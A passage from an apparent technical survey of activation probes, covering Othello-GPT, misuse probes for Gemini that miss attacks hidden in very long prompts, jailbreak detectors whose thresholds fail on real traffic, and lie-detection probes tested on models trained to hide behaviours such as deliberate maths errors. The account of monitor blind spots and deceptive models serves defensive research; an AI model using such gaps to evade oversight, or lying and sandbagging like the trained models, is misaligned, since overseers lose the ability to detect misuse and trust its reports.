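The linear probe for relative labels therefore provides strong evidence that the model tracks flips, but the one for colours provides none. The MLP's 89.2% is well below the roughly 98% in the earlier studies, probably because Garg trained on only about 4,700 positions per square. With the same amount of data, the linear probe did far better on labels that didn't require learning an XOR.

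Both original groups also edited the activations to test whether the model used the board. Li and colleagues changed them by gradient descent until the MLP probe classified one disc as a different colour, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The average number of wrong or missing moves fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could reach. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the linear probe's direction at each layer, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Li and colleagues' edits showed that the model used information about the board, but not whether that information was stored linearly.

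The model does not always seem to use the board state. Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board from about move 30 onwards, so the model may have shortcuts for the endgame. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) fine-tuned several Othello models on small new tasks and found that the models did not generalise according to the board state.

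### A puzzle with one hidden feature

In Othello-GPT, changing the labels made the board linearly decodable. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, a 2026 competition, used a model with one feature hidden from linear probes for a different reason. The model predicts eight yes/no features of a short text, such as whether it mentions a food or is phrased as a question. At one layer, seven of these features each have a direction in activation space. Entrants had to find the eighth and explain how the model represented it.

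The nonlinear feature was found by training two probes for each feature on the same activations, a logistic regression and a small MLP. Both probes would fail on a feature that the model had discarded, but only the logistic regression would fail on a nonlinear one. For seven features, both probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99. For the eighth, whether the text mentions a country, the logistic regression scored 0.49 and the MLP 0.99.

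Entrants found that the model encoded whether a text mentioned a country as distance from a central point. Texts that mentioned a country lay near the centre, and the others lay further out on both sides, mainly along the direction that also encoded food. The side showed whether the text mentioned a food. Suppose the positions along this direction are +1 and −1 for texts with a country and +3 and −3 for texts without one, all equally common. Every text with a country then scores above half of the texts without one and below the other half, so the position has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Squaring the position separates the two groups, giving 1 for texts with a country and 9 for texts without one. In the real model, the squared position alone had an AUROC of about 0.98.

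The depth profile also showed that the information was present in the second hidden layer. Linear probes for this feature had an accuracy of about 99% at the first hidden layer, 43% at the second and 96% at the third. Each layer of this network receives only the output of the one before, so the third layer could not have recovered information that the second had lost.

Edits to the activations confirmed that the model used their distance from the centre. When an entrant moved activations outward, the model's answer changed from "country" to "no country" 99% of the time. Moving them inward reversed the change 82% of the time. BlueDot designed the puzzle around this unusual representation, so the result shows that a model can use it but not how often models do.

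### What a failed probe rules out

A linear probe that stays at chance is evidence against a linear readout of that label, at that layer and token position, with that amount of training data. Changing any of these can change the result. The probe failed in Othello-GPT because of the label and in the puzzle because of the layer, so neither failure meant that the information was absent.

Training an MLP probe as well is a sensible next step, but if it has little training data, its failure is only limited evidence that the information is absent. An MLP has more parameters to estimate than a linear probe, so it can miss a nonlinear pattern that it would find with more examples. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compared the two kinds of probe in 72 settings with 300 examples each. The MLP's AUROC was typically 0.015 lower than the linear probe's, and it was more than 0.005 higher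 in only four settings.

Results from larger language models are mixed. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used activations from before the model answered to predict whether the answer would be correct. For GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and an MLP had 0.76, which suggests some of the information was nonlinear. But when the target was the model's success rate instead of a yes/no label, the MLP lost more accuracy than the linear probe at high reasoning settings.

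Even the failure of several nonlinear methods is hard to interpret. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) added vectors to the activations of six models to make them perform twelve simple tasks. In five of the 72 combinations of model and task, only an MLP could decode the answer from the activations. In another five, the added vector produced the right answer 46% to 90% of the time, but neither the MLP nor two simpler methods could decode it. The information may have been in a form that all three missed. Or the answer may not have been there yet, and the added vector may have caused later layers to compute it.

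An MLP's success can mislead in the opposite way. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that if a probe can represent any function, a good score may reflect the probe's own power, and therefore argues for restricted families of nonlinear probes. A control task, like the one for parts of speech, can reveal the problem. On a task about the colours of objects, the MLP in *Steerable but Not Decodable* had the correct answer among its top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time. With control labels, the figure was 88% to 99%, and in all six models it was at least as high as with the real labels.

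## Google's misuse probes on very long prompts: alarms on almost nothing or almost everything

In Othello-GPT, the choice of labels determined whether a linear probe could read the board. The pooling rule can matter just as much for a probe that monitors whole prompts. In January 2026 Google DeepMind published *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a study of probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens. All the probes did reasonably well on short prompts, but on prompts close to that limit, some missed almost every attack and others flagged most of the harmless prompts.

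### Long prompts only in the test data

The researchers took activations from the layer halfway through the model. An appendix lists 3,175 training prompts: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and 41 attacks spread over several conversation turns. According to the main text, the training data also included "hard negatives", harmless questions about security that resemble attacks. The validation data, which the researchers used to set thresholds, contained only short attacks and ordinary short prompts.

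The test data covered nine kinds of prompt, two of them very long. The harmless long prompts combined a coding request with a large amount of code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The long attacks combined a short harmful request with a similarly large amount of code. For the main comparison, the researchers kept long prompts out of the training and validation data because training on them takes a lot of compute.

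Each probe's threshold was the one with the lowest weighted error on the validation data:

weighted error = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Here eᵢ is the error rate on one kind of prompt. Its weight wᵢ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. This weighting makes sense for a monitor whose traffic is almost entirely harmless.

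### Opposite failures with the same kind of threshold

The researchers trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. These are some of the results as printed, where "missed" refers to attacks and "flagged" to harmless prompts:

| Probe and pooling rule | Short, missed | Short, flagged | Long, missed | Long, flagged | Test error |
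|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 1.05% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 11.37% | 1.01% | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention, weighted average | 9.98% | 0.3% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8.35% | 1.88% | 0.0% | 43.97% | 21.93% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 9.51% | 1.12% | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.14% |
| Attention, maximum over short windows | 8.58% | 0.7% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
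| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 0.6% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |

The linear probe in the first row averages the scores of all tokens. Its sensitivity was 86.31% on short prompts and 0.87% on long ones, while its specificity stayed near 99%. Its balanced accuracy fell from 92.6% to 50.2%, and a probe that never flags anything would get 50%.

The 20-head probe had the opposite problem, raising too many false alarms. It passes each activation through a small neural network, then computes 20 scores per token, one for each "head". The probe's output is the sum of each head's highest score in the prompt. On long prompts, its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was 17.86%.

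Two comparisons in the table suggest that pooling is the cause. The first two probes were both trained with a mean over tokens. In use, the second takes the highest value of a moving average that gives the latest token half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. This change raised sensitivity on long prompts from 0.87% to 98.27% and lowered specificity from 99.5% to 86.45%. The third and fourth rows show the same reversal for attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. The researchers chose the threshold and the starting point separately for each row, so pooling isn't the only difference within each pair, but the activations in long prompts clearly still contained usable information about the attacks.

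The linear probe was probably weaker than it needed to be. On public datasets, the study's linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for logistic regressions from earlier work. The researchers blame training settings they had tuned for much larger probes. Better training might have improved the results on short prompts, but it would not have fixed the problem with averaging.

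### Why a mean misses a short request in a long prompt

Suppose an ordinary token scores −1, a token in a harmful request scores 9, and the probe flags a prompt if the mean score is above zero. If a 40-token prompt contains ten harmful-request tokens, the mean is (10 × 9 − 30 × 1)/40 = 1.5, and the probe flags it. If a 900,000-token prompt contains the same ten, the mean is about −0.9999, and the probe doesn't flag it. Ten such tokens can raise the mean above zero only if the prompt has fewer than 100 tokens.

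Lowering the threshold would hardly help. If the scores of ordinary tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 900,000 scores has a standard deviation of about 0.001. The harmful request raises the mean by only 0.0001, so the AUROC is about 0.53. The mean scores of real collections of code probably differ by much more than 0.001, which would make the ranking worse. By contrast, the probes with shifted scores in the constructed sweep still ranked messages almost perfectly and needed only a new threshold. The Gemini study doesn't report AUROC on long prompts, so we can't tell how much a new threshold would have helped its linear probe.

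Learned weights delay the dilution but don't prevent it. Suppose an attention probe gives each of the ten tokens 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. Those ten tokens then have 91% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but 1.1% in a 900,000-token prompt. The paper's text says that attention weighting causes too many alarms on long prompts, but in its results the probe with attention weighting missed 87.88% of attacks and raised no false alarms.

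Cunningham and colleagues had already attributed the weakness of mean-pooled probes on long inputs to dilution. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) separated the effects of dilution and length on guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. When they placed harmful texts in harmless Wikipedia passages, average sensitivity fell from 76.04% at 256 words to 25.10% at 32,768 words. When they reached the same lengths by repeating the harmful text, sensitivity fell only from 85.41% to 67.50%. Dilution therefore explains most of the loss, and length itself some of it. Guard models don't explicitly average token scores, but in six that the researchers examined more closely, the share of attention on the harmful text fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1.

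### Why a maximum flags long harmless prompts

Taking the maximum score doesn't dilute the harmful request, because the request's ten tokens still score 9 however long the prompt is. But each additional token gives a harmless prompt another chance to get a high score.

Suppose again that ordinary tokens score −1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and that scores are normally distributed and independent. A threshold of 3.75 is 4.75 standard deviations above the average, so about one ordinary token in a million exceeds it. If q is that probability, the chance that a harmless prompt of n tokens causes an alarm is

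1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

The chance of a false alarm on a harmless prompt is about 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 60% for 900,000. The expected highest score in a harmless prompt rises from about 2.2 to 3.8, which is above the threshold. A researcher who tested the probe only on short prompts would find almost no false alarms.

In real text, neighbouring tokens have related scores, so there are fewer independent chances of a high score than there are tokens. The number of heads may also matter. A similar probe with 10 heads flagged 7.76% of the long harmless prompts, while the one with 20 flagged 82.14%. Adding up more maxima gives the total more room to rise, but the results for these probes also varied widely between starting points.

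Chen and colleagues observed the same rise when they split texts into chunks and flagged a text if a guard model flagged any chunk. With 64-word chunks, the false-positive rate was 21.78% for texts of four chunks and 75.45% for texts of 512 chunks. They had removed Wikipedia passages that any of several guard models flagged as unsafe, so unfiltered text might cause more false alarms. With 512-word chunks, the longest texts had only 64 chunks, and their false-positive rate was lower, at 34.93%.

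A stricter threshold can recover some of the lost specificity. In an appendix, the Gemini researchers reduced the weight of missed attacks from 5 to 1, which favours stricter thresholds. The 20-head probe then flagged 23.40% of the long harmless prompts instead of 82.14%, and still missed only 0.87% of the long attacks. But on short prompts, the share of missed attacks rose from 9.51% to 18.33%. The new weights may also have changed which of the 100 trained versions the researchers selected, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference.

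### A low test error despite missing nearly every long attack

The last column of the table combines the error rates on all nine kinds of test prompt into one weighted error. For the linear probe it is only 6.18%, even though the probe missed 99.13% of the long attacks.

A useless detector can have a low weighted error, just as a probe that always guesses the larger class can have high accuracy. In a simplified case with only ordinary prompts, weighted 50, and one kind of attack, weighted 5, a detector that never flags anything has a weighted error of (50 × 0% + 5 × 100%)/55 = 9.1%. A detector that flags everything is also useless, but its error is 90.9%. This weighting also explains why the test error is 6.18% for the probe that flags almost nothing on long prompts and 38.14% for the one that flags almost everything.

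In the appendix that gives missed attacks a lower weight, the linear probe missed 100.00% of the long attacks and flagged 0.00% of the long harmless prompts, yet its reported test error was 1.63%. The attention probe had a test error of 0.94%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger language model that the researchers prompted to classify the same inputs. But the attention probe missed 92.21% of the long attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13.42%.

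The weights are a reasonable way to choose a threshold when false alarms on ordinary traffic are a serious problem. They are less suitable for deciding whether a monitor is safe to use, because attackers can choose the kind of prompt on which it fails. Readers need the error rates for each kind of prompt, which the paper also reports, to see such a weakness.

### Short windows, long training data and a second classifier

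The probe that the researchers selected for further experiments computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result. In the invented example, a window that contains the whole harmful request still averages 9. The averages of ordinary windows have a standard deviation of only 0.32, so a threshold of 3.75 is now 15 standard deviations above their mean. Real scores within a window are correlated, which makes the benefit smaller. Even so, the probe, trained only on short prompts, missed just 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged 1.23% of the long harmless prompts.

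This solves only the problem of long prompts. The same probe missed 26.25% of the attacks spread over several turns and 42.46% of those adapted to evade detection.

Even a maximum over windows can give too much influence to a few words. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found that technical terms caused false alarms in harmless scientific conversations. They averaged the eight highest-scoring windows instead of using only the highest. On chemical-weapons test sets with Llama 3.1, the area under the ROC curve, with the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale, was 80.96% for this method and 70.11% for the Gemini researchers' window probe. An existing method that gives high-scoring windows more weight reached 78.93%, and its gap to the new method was smaller than the variation between training runs. The conversations averaged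 about 3,000 tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how the method performs on prompts 300 times longer.

The best pooling rule also depends on the target. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared pooling rules for detecting environmental, social and governance topics. The last token worked best for environmental topics, and the maximum worked best for social and governance topics.

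Training on long prompts also works. It cut the attention probe's miss rate on long attacks from 87.88% to 1.34%, with false alarms on 1.17% of the long harmless prompts. But training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the processors' memory and had to be loaded in parts. The window probe came close to these results without the extra cost.

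A third remedy is a cascade, in which the probe clears prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and passes the rest to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending Flash about 8% of prompts gave a lower test error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the confidence intervals were wide. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) suggests that such combinations help because a probe and a separate classifier make more independent errors than two separate classifiers do.

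A cascade can correct a probe's mistake only if the probe's score for that input falls in the uncertain range. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a stronger second classifier never receives an attack that the first one scores as clearly harmless. With the invented mean-pooled scores, a long attack scores −0.9999 and harmless code scores −1, so the cascade would have to send nearly every long prompt to the language model to catch the attack.

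## Jailbreak detectors on real user traffic: good ranking, poor detection at a fixed threshold

Google's researchers set their thresholds on short prompts, and several probes then failed on very long ones. A threshold can also fail on prompts of ordinary length if they come from a different source. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in jailbreak detectors. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to make a model help with something it would normally refuse. They set thresholds on harmless prompts from a curated dataset, then applied those thresholds to prompts real people had sent to chatbots.

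One of their detectors is a linear probe, a logistic regression trained on 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. They trained one probe for each of four chat models and chose its layer by cross-validation on the training prompts. The test attacks came from twelve jailbreak families not included in the training data.

### Setting a threshold on harmless prompts

To allow a share α of false alarms, the researchers ran the probe on a set C of harmless prompts and took the score that only a share α of them exceeded:

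τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores w·h + b over all prompts in C.

With 200 prompts and α = 5%, the threshold lies just below the ten highest scores. This method needs no examples of attacks and works with scores on any scale. But it controls the false-positive rate only for prompts that resemble those in C.

The curated prompts were 200 instructions from a dataset called Dolly. The real prompts came from two collections of chatbot conversations, ToxicChat and WildChat, with 500 harmless test prompts from each. A threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms gave the linear probe these rates:

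| Model | False alarms on ToxicChat | False alarms on WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19.8% | 23.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4% | 17.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.6% | 25.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.4% | 15.2% |

With 200 calibration prompts, chance could push the rate up to about 9%, but all eight rates are higher than that, probably because 300 of the 800 harmless training prompts also came from Dolly. Tehabsim and colleagues kept those 300 out of the calibration set, but the probe had still learned from prompts of the same kind, and it gave Dolly prompts lower scores than real users' prompts. A threshold that 95% of Dolly prompts stay below is therefore too low for real traffic. Thresholds set on one collection of real conversations worked better on the other, though not perfectly.

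A threshold can also be too strict. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small recurrent network, not a linear probe, on a model's activations. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, many of them chosen to be difficult. The network flagged 5.44% of harmless test sessions from the same sources, but only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. On coding traffic alone, a lower threshold would have stayed within the 5% limit and might have caught more attacks.

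### How many harmless examples a guarantee needs

A quantile estimated from a small sample is uncertain. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) accounts for this with the rule that if the threshold is the highest of m harmless scores, the true false-positive rate is below about 3/m with 95% confidence. That confidence requires 59 harmless examples for a rate below 5% and 299 for a rate below 1%.

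One of Gao's four tests had only 23 independent harmless examples. With so few, the rule sets the threshold to infinity, so the monitor flags nothing. Gao does not count the resulting false-positive rate of zero as a success, because the monitor labels every example harmless.

The guarantee also assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. In another test, monitors had to predict whether an AI agent that had just read planted instructions in a tool's output would follow them. Thresholds that should have kept the false-alarm rate below 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. Gao estimates that an excess as large as the 18.7% result would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time, so the calibration and test cases probably came from different distributions.

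The examples must also match the unit on which alarms are counted, such as a whole prompt or a whole task, because false alarms add up over the tokens of a long prompt and over repeated attempts at a task. If each attempt has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent attempts would set off at least one alarm on about 40% of harmless tasks.

### How a high AUROC can go with almost no detection

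When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, the linear probe's false-positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts fell to roughly 3% to 5%. Sensitivity fell too. On Llama-2, the average over the twelve attack families dropped from 95.4% to 70.5%, so the earlier figure had depended on a false-positive rate four times the intended one. These are the results with the new thresholds, with one attack family, SAA, shown separately:

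| Model | Mean AUROC | Mean sensitivity, 5% setting | Mean sensitivity, 1% setting | AUROC for SAA | Sensitivity for SAA, 5% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% | 0.882 | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% | 0.586 | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.881 | 50.6% | 28.6% | 0.968 | 46.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.889 | 40.3% | 18.8% | 0.885 | 0% |

At the 1% setting, the linear probe had the highest mean sensitivity of the four activation- and gradient-based detectors on every model except Vicuna.

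On Llama-2, the probe flagged one of 500 SAA prompts, even though a random SAA prompt outscored a random harmless one 88% of the time. An invented example shows how both can be true. Two attack families have the same AUROC of 0.88, and the probe flags scores above 5:

| Score | Harmless prompts | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 (flagged) | 5% | 0% | 80% |
| 4 to 5 | 6% | 0% | 3% |
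| 3 to 4 | 2% | 100% | 0% |
| Below 3 | 87% | 0% | 17% |

Every prompt in family A scores above 87% of the harmless prompts and ties with another 2%, which gives an AUROC of 0.87 + 0.01 = 0.88. The other 11% of harmless prompts score higher than all of family A, so with a threshold that only 5% of harmless prompts exceed, sensitivity for family A is 0%. Sensitivity for family B is 80% at the same threshold, but the other 20% of its prompts score so low that its AUROC is no higher than family A's.

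If every attack scores below a threshold with false-positive rate α, the AUROC can still be as high as 1 − α, which is 0.95 at the 5% setting and 0.99 at the 1% setting. If harmless and SAA scores on Llama-2 had both followed normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.882 would have meant a sensitivity of about 51% at the 5% setting. The measured sensitivity was 0.2%, which suggests that the SAA scores were bunched below the threshold, as in family A.

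Bunching is plausible because the 500 SAA prompts share one underlying request. But that can't be the whole explanation. Tehabsim and colleagues built a second SAA set from 850 different requests, and another detector, MTK, still caught only 11.2% of them on Llama-2.

Other kinds of monitor also rank well but miss many cases at a fixed threshold. Gao combined activations with word features to detect high-stakes requests and obtained an AUROC of 0.957, with a sensitivity of 64% at the 5% setting. In the test with planted instructions, a probe on averaged activations had an AUROC of 0.922 but flagged none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. These last two results are only roughly comparable, because the AUROC is based on single attempts and each case includes up to ten.

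The probe with the highest AUROC may therefore not be the best one at a fixed threshold. When Gao trained a refusal predictor to rank well at false-positive rates up to 10%, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its sensitivity at the 10% setting rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. Gao ran this exploratory test after seeing earlier test results, and a similar attempt for the 5% setting reduced sensitivity from 71.9% to 57.4%.

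### Ranking failures and threshold failures

The linear probe caught almost no SAA prompts on either Llama model, but for different reasons. On Llama-3, it barely ranked these attacks above harmless prompts (AUROC 0.586), so any threshold low enough to catch most of them would also flag a large share of harmless traffic. On Llama-2, the ranking was good overall, but the attacks scored just below the threshold, which Tehabsim and colleagues call an operating-point failure.

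Their clearest example of a threshold failure comes from MTK, which is not a linear probe but compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts at every layer. On Llama-2, its sensitivity for SAA rose from 11% to 100% as its false-positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%, which is only 11 more false alarms among the 500 harmless test prompts. A slightly different calibration sample could have changed the reported sensitivity from very poor to perfect, so a single sensitivity figure is weak evidence of how well MTK detects an attack family like this. Plotting sensitivity over a range of false-positive rates would show the jump.

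Because some harmless prompts score above the attacks, this kind of threshold failure is harder to fix than the misplaced thresholds in the constructed sweep, where a new threshold restored both sensitivity and specificity. On Llama-2, an average of 11.8% of harmless prompts outscored each SAA prompt. If the SAA scores are close together, the linear probe could catch those prompts only with a false-positive rate of around 12%.

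The acceptable false alarm rate depends on what happens after an alarm. In Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the first classifier passes flagged conversations to a stronger one instead of refusing them, so more false alarms are acceptable. If every alarm blocked a user, even a 1% false alarm rate could be too high.

Changing the reference examples can improve detection of one jailbreak family but may weaken detection of others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with SAA-like ones and reset the threshold. On Llama-3, sensitivity for SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, sensitivity fell both for SAA and for the other families, where it dropped from 47.2% to 9.5%.

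Adding a second detector may be a better remedy. The study's simplest baseline, which measures how improbable the text is under the model, had a mean AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.60. Yet it caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, even at the 1% setting. An average over attack families can therefore hide a detector's strengths as well as its weaknesses.

All these figures count the attack prompts the detectors flagged, not the harmful answers they prevented. The tests also used published attacks that nobody had adapted to the detectors, so a determined attacker could probably evade detection more often.

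### Medical answers and the 0.5 cutoff

A quantile threshold needs only the order of the scores and a suitable set of harmless prompts. A cutoff of 0.5 relies on the probe's output being a meaningful probability. A probe's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the inputs it scores at 0.8 are positive. This sense of "calibrated" is different from the one in "calibrating a threshold".

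Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained linear probes to tell correct from incorrect answers to medical exam questions. The training texts were in textbook style. The test set had 100 other questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and a language model had rewritten them in four styles. For Llama-3-8B, the results were as follows, with sensitivity and specificity worked out here from the published accuracy and F1 scores:

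| Style | AUROC | Sensitivity at 0.5 | Specificity at 0.5 | Accuracy at 0.5 | Best cutoff by Youden's J | Accuracy at that cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.808 | 74% | 74% | 74% | 0.64 | 76.5% |
| Patient | 0.730 | 51% | 78% | 64.5% | 0.97 | 67.5% |
| Clinical note | 0.681 | 84% | 35% | 59.5% | 1.00 | 65% |
| Colloquial | 0.699 | 45% | 81% | 63% | 0.04 | 68% |

The probe ranked answers somewhat less well in the new styles, and its scores also shifted. At a cutoff of 0.5, it accepted most answers written as clinical notes, including 65% of the incorrect ones, but rejected more than half of the correct answers in colloquial style. The direction of the shift depended on the model. On clinical notes, the probe for Gemma-3-4B had a sensitivity of 11% and a specificity of 96%, so it put nearly all answers in the same class. The probe for Qwen2.5-7B had a sensitivity of 83%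 and a specificity of 25%.

The best cutoffs range from 0.04 to 1.00, and Mishra and colleagues conclude from this that a threshold tuned on one style doesn't transfer to another. The shifts in sensitivity and specificity support their conclusion, but the range of cutoffs makes the problem look worse than it is. Many of the probe's probabilities lie very close to 0 or 1, so a large change in the cutoff can affect few answers. For patient-style text, moving it from 0.5 to 0.97 corrected a net of only six answers out of 200. Even that gain is optimistic, because the researchers chose the cutoff on the test data.

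They also measured the expected calibration error, which is the gap between the mean predicted probability and the actual share of positives, averaged over bins of inputs grouped by predicted probability (usually ten bins). The mean error over the four models and four styles was 0.341. Platt scaling, a common remedy, reduced it to 0.135. This method replaces a score s with sigmoid(a·s + c), where a and c are fitted on new labelled examples.

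Fifteen of the 16 combinations still had a calibration error above 0.05, the usual limit for a well-calibrated classifier. That limit is hard to meet with only 100 answers per combination. If the answers fell evenly into five bins, even perfectly calibrated probabilities would show an error of about 0.09 from chance alone.

### Success predictions in ten languages

Platt scaling with a positive slope *a* doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't improve AUROC. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between ranking and calibration with a set of problems. A model solves half of them 75% of the time and the other half 25% of the time. A probe that outputs 0.75 for the first half and 0.25 for the second has an AUROC of 0.75 and no calibration error. If it outputs 1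 and 0 instead, its AUROC is the same but its calibration error is 0.25. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has no calibration error, but its AUROC is only 0.5.

Their experiment used 3,000 mathematics problems in ten languages. Linear probes read the last token of the problem and predicted how often the model would solve it. For the model Qwen3-4B, the averages over the nine languages other than English were:

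| Training data | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.729 | 0.125 |
| All ten languages, same total size | 0.741 | 0.043 |
| The language tested | 0.758 | 0.031 |

The English-trained probe kept most of its ranking ability, but its calibration error was four times that of probes trained in the language tested. Qwen3-4B solved 72% of the problems in English and 15% in Swahili, so the same score can correspond to very different success rates. Paganelli and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the English-trained probe, using the same two parameters for every language. This reduced the error only to 0.099, probably because each language needed a different correction.

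Poor calibration matters here because the researchers used the probabilities to choose which of eight model configurations should answer each problem. If the probabilities for one configuration are too high, the system sends it too many problems, even when the probe ranks the problems correctly for every configuration. With English-trained probes, the system solved at most 80.8% of the test problems. Platt scaling raised this to 85.0%, and probes trained on all ten languages reached 86.6%, slightly above the 85.9% from always using the strongest configuration. The multilingual probes also ranked problems better, so calibration explains only part of their advantage.

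## Lie-detection probes re-tested by the UK AI Security Institute

A threshold that works on curated prompts can fail on real traffic, and one computed from the wrong scores can be wrong from the start. In *Did you lie?* (June 2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported such an error in the code for an earlier deception probe. They also compared that probe with three other lie detectors, on models told to lie and on models trained to lie. The probes did much worse on the trained models, but some of the apparent misses may not have been lies.

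### Four lie detectors

The earlier probe, called Apollo in the study, comes from 2025 work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Its training examples are factual statements with the last five words removed, each preceded by a system prompt that tells the model either to be honest or to deceive. The probe learns to distinguish the two cases using the activations at the last five remaining tokens. When the probe is used, its score is the average of the token scores across the model's answer, excluding any written reasoning.

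The Did-You-Lie (DYL) probe is new in this study. The researchers ask the model whether it lied in its last message, and the probe reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer. The training examples include models that lied and denied it, so the probe can't rely on the answer itself.

The third detector uses 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions instead, and classifies the model by the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no". The fourth uses the language model GPT-5.5 Pro as a judge, which reads the whole conversation, including the model's reasoning but not its system prompt. The judge rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as a detection.

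The thresholds for the first three detectors are meant to flag 1% of ordinary answers to Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The researchers searched over layers and types of classifier, including a small neural network, so some of the probes may not be linear.

### A percentile of tokens instead of answers

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a sensitivity of at least 96% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying the released code's threshold calculation, which differed from the described method. The described method averages the token scores within each harmless answer and uses the 99th percentile of those averages as the threshold, so that 1% of the answers exceed it. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the answers and used the 99th percentile of the individual token scores. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, sensitivity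 on a roleplaying test set fell from 96% to 73.2%.

The two percentiles differ because an answer's average score varies much less than the scores of single tokens. Suppose 1,000 harmless answers have 100 tokens each, and the token scores are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. One token in 100 scores above 0.99, but only one answer in 100 has an average above about 0.57.

If five-token replies with averages spread evenly from 3 to 4 replace 20 of these answers, they contribute only 100 of the 98,100 tokens, so they hardly affect the token percentile. But they make up 2% of the answers, so the 99th percentile of the averages now falls among them.

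| Harmless answers | 99th percentile of token scores | 99th percentile of answer averages |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 long | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| 980 long, 20 short with high scores | 0.99 | 3.5 |

In the first row, the token threshold is too strict for averages, so the probe would miss lies. In the second row, it is too lenient, so the probe would flag all 20 short replies, twice the intended number of false alarms. But the probe would also catch a deceptive answer with an average of 2, which the correct threshold would miss.

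The fall in sensitivity implies that the correct threshold was the higher one, as in the second row. The original 96% therefore came with a false-positive rate above 1% on the calibration answers. Cooney and colleagues don't explain why the correct threshold was higher. Short replies with high scores could have raised it, as could a few extreme tokens in longer answers. The error doesn't affect AUROC.

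### Lies on instruction and lies from training

Cooney and colleagues tested lying on instruction by giving 31 open models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, trivia questions and system prompts that induced either honesty or lying. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly with a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlations between their balanced accuracy and a capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71.

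They also trained 13 models to lie, starting from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The models had seven hidden behaviours between them. For example, one model assumes the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender, and another makes deliberate mistakes on maths questions in English but denies doing so. To test the models, they asked directly about the hidden behaviour. As controls, they asked about things the model had no reason to lie about, such as whether it knew the user's age.

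These are the median scores:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| DYL probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
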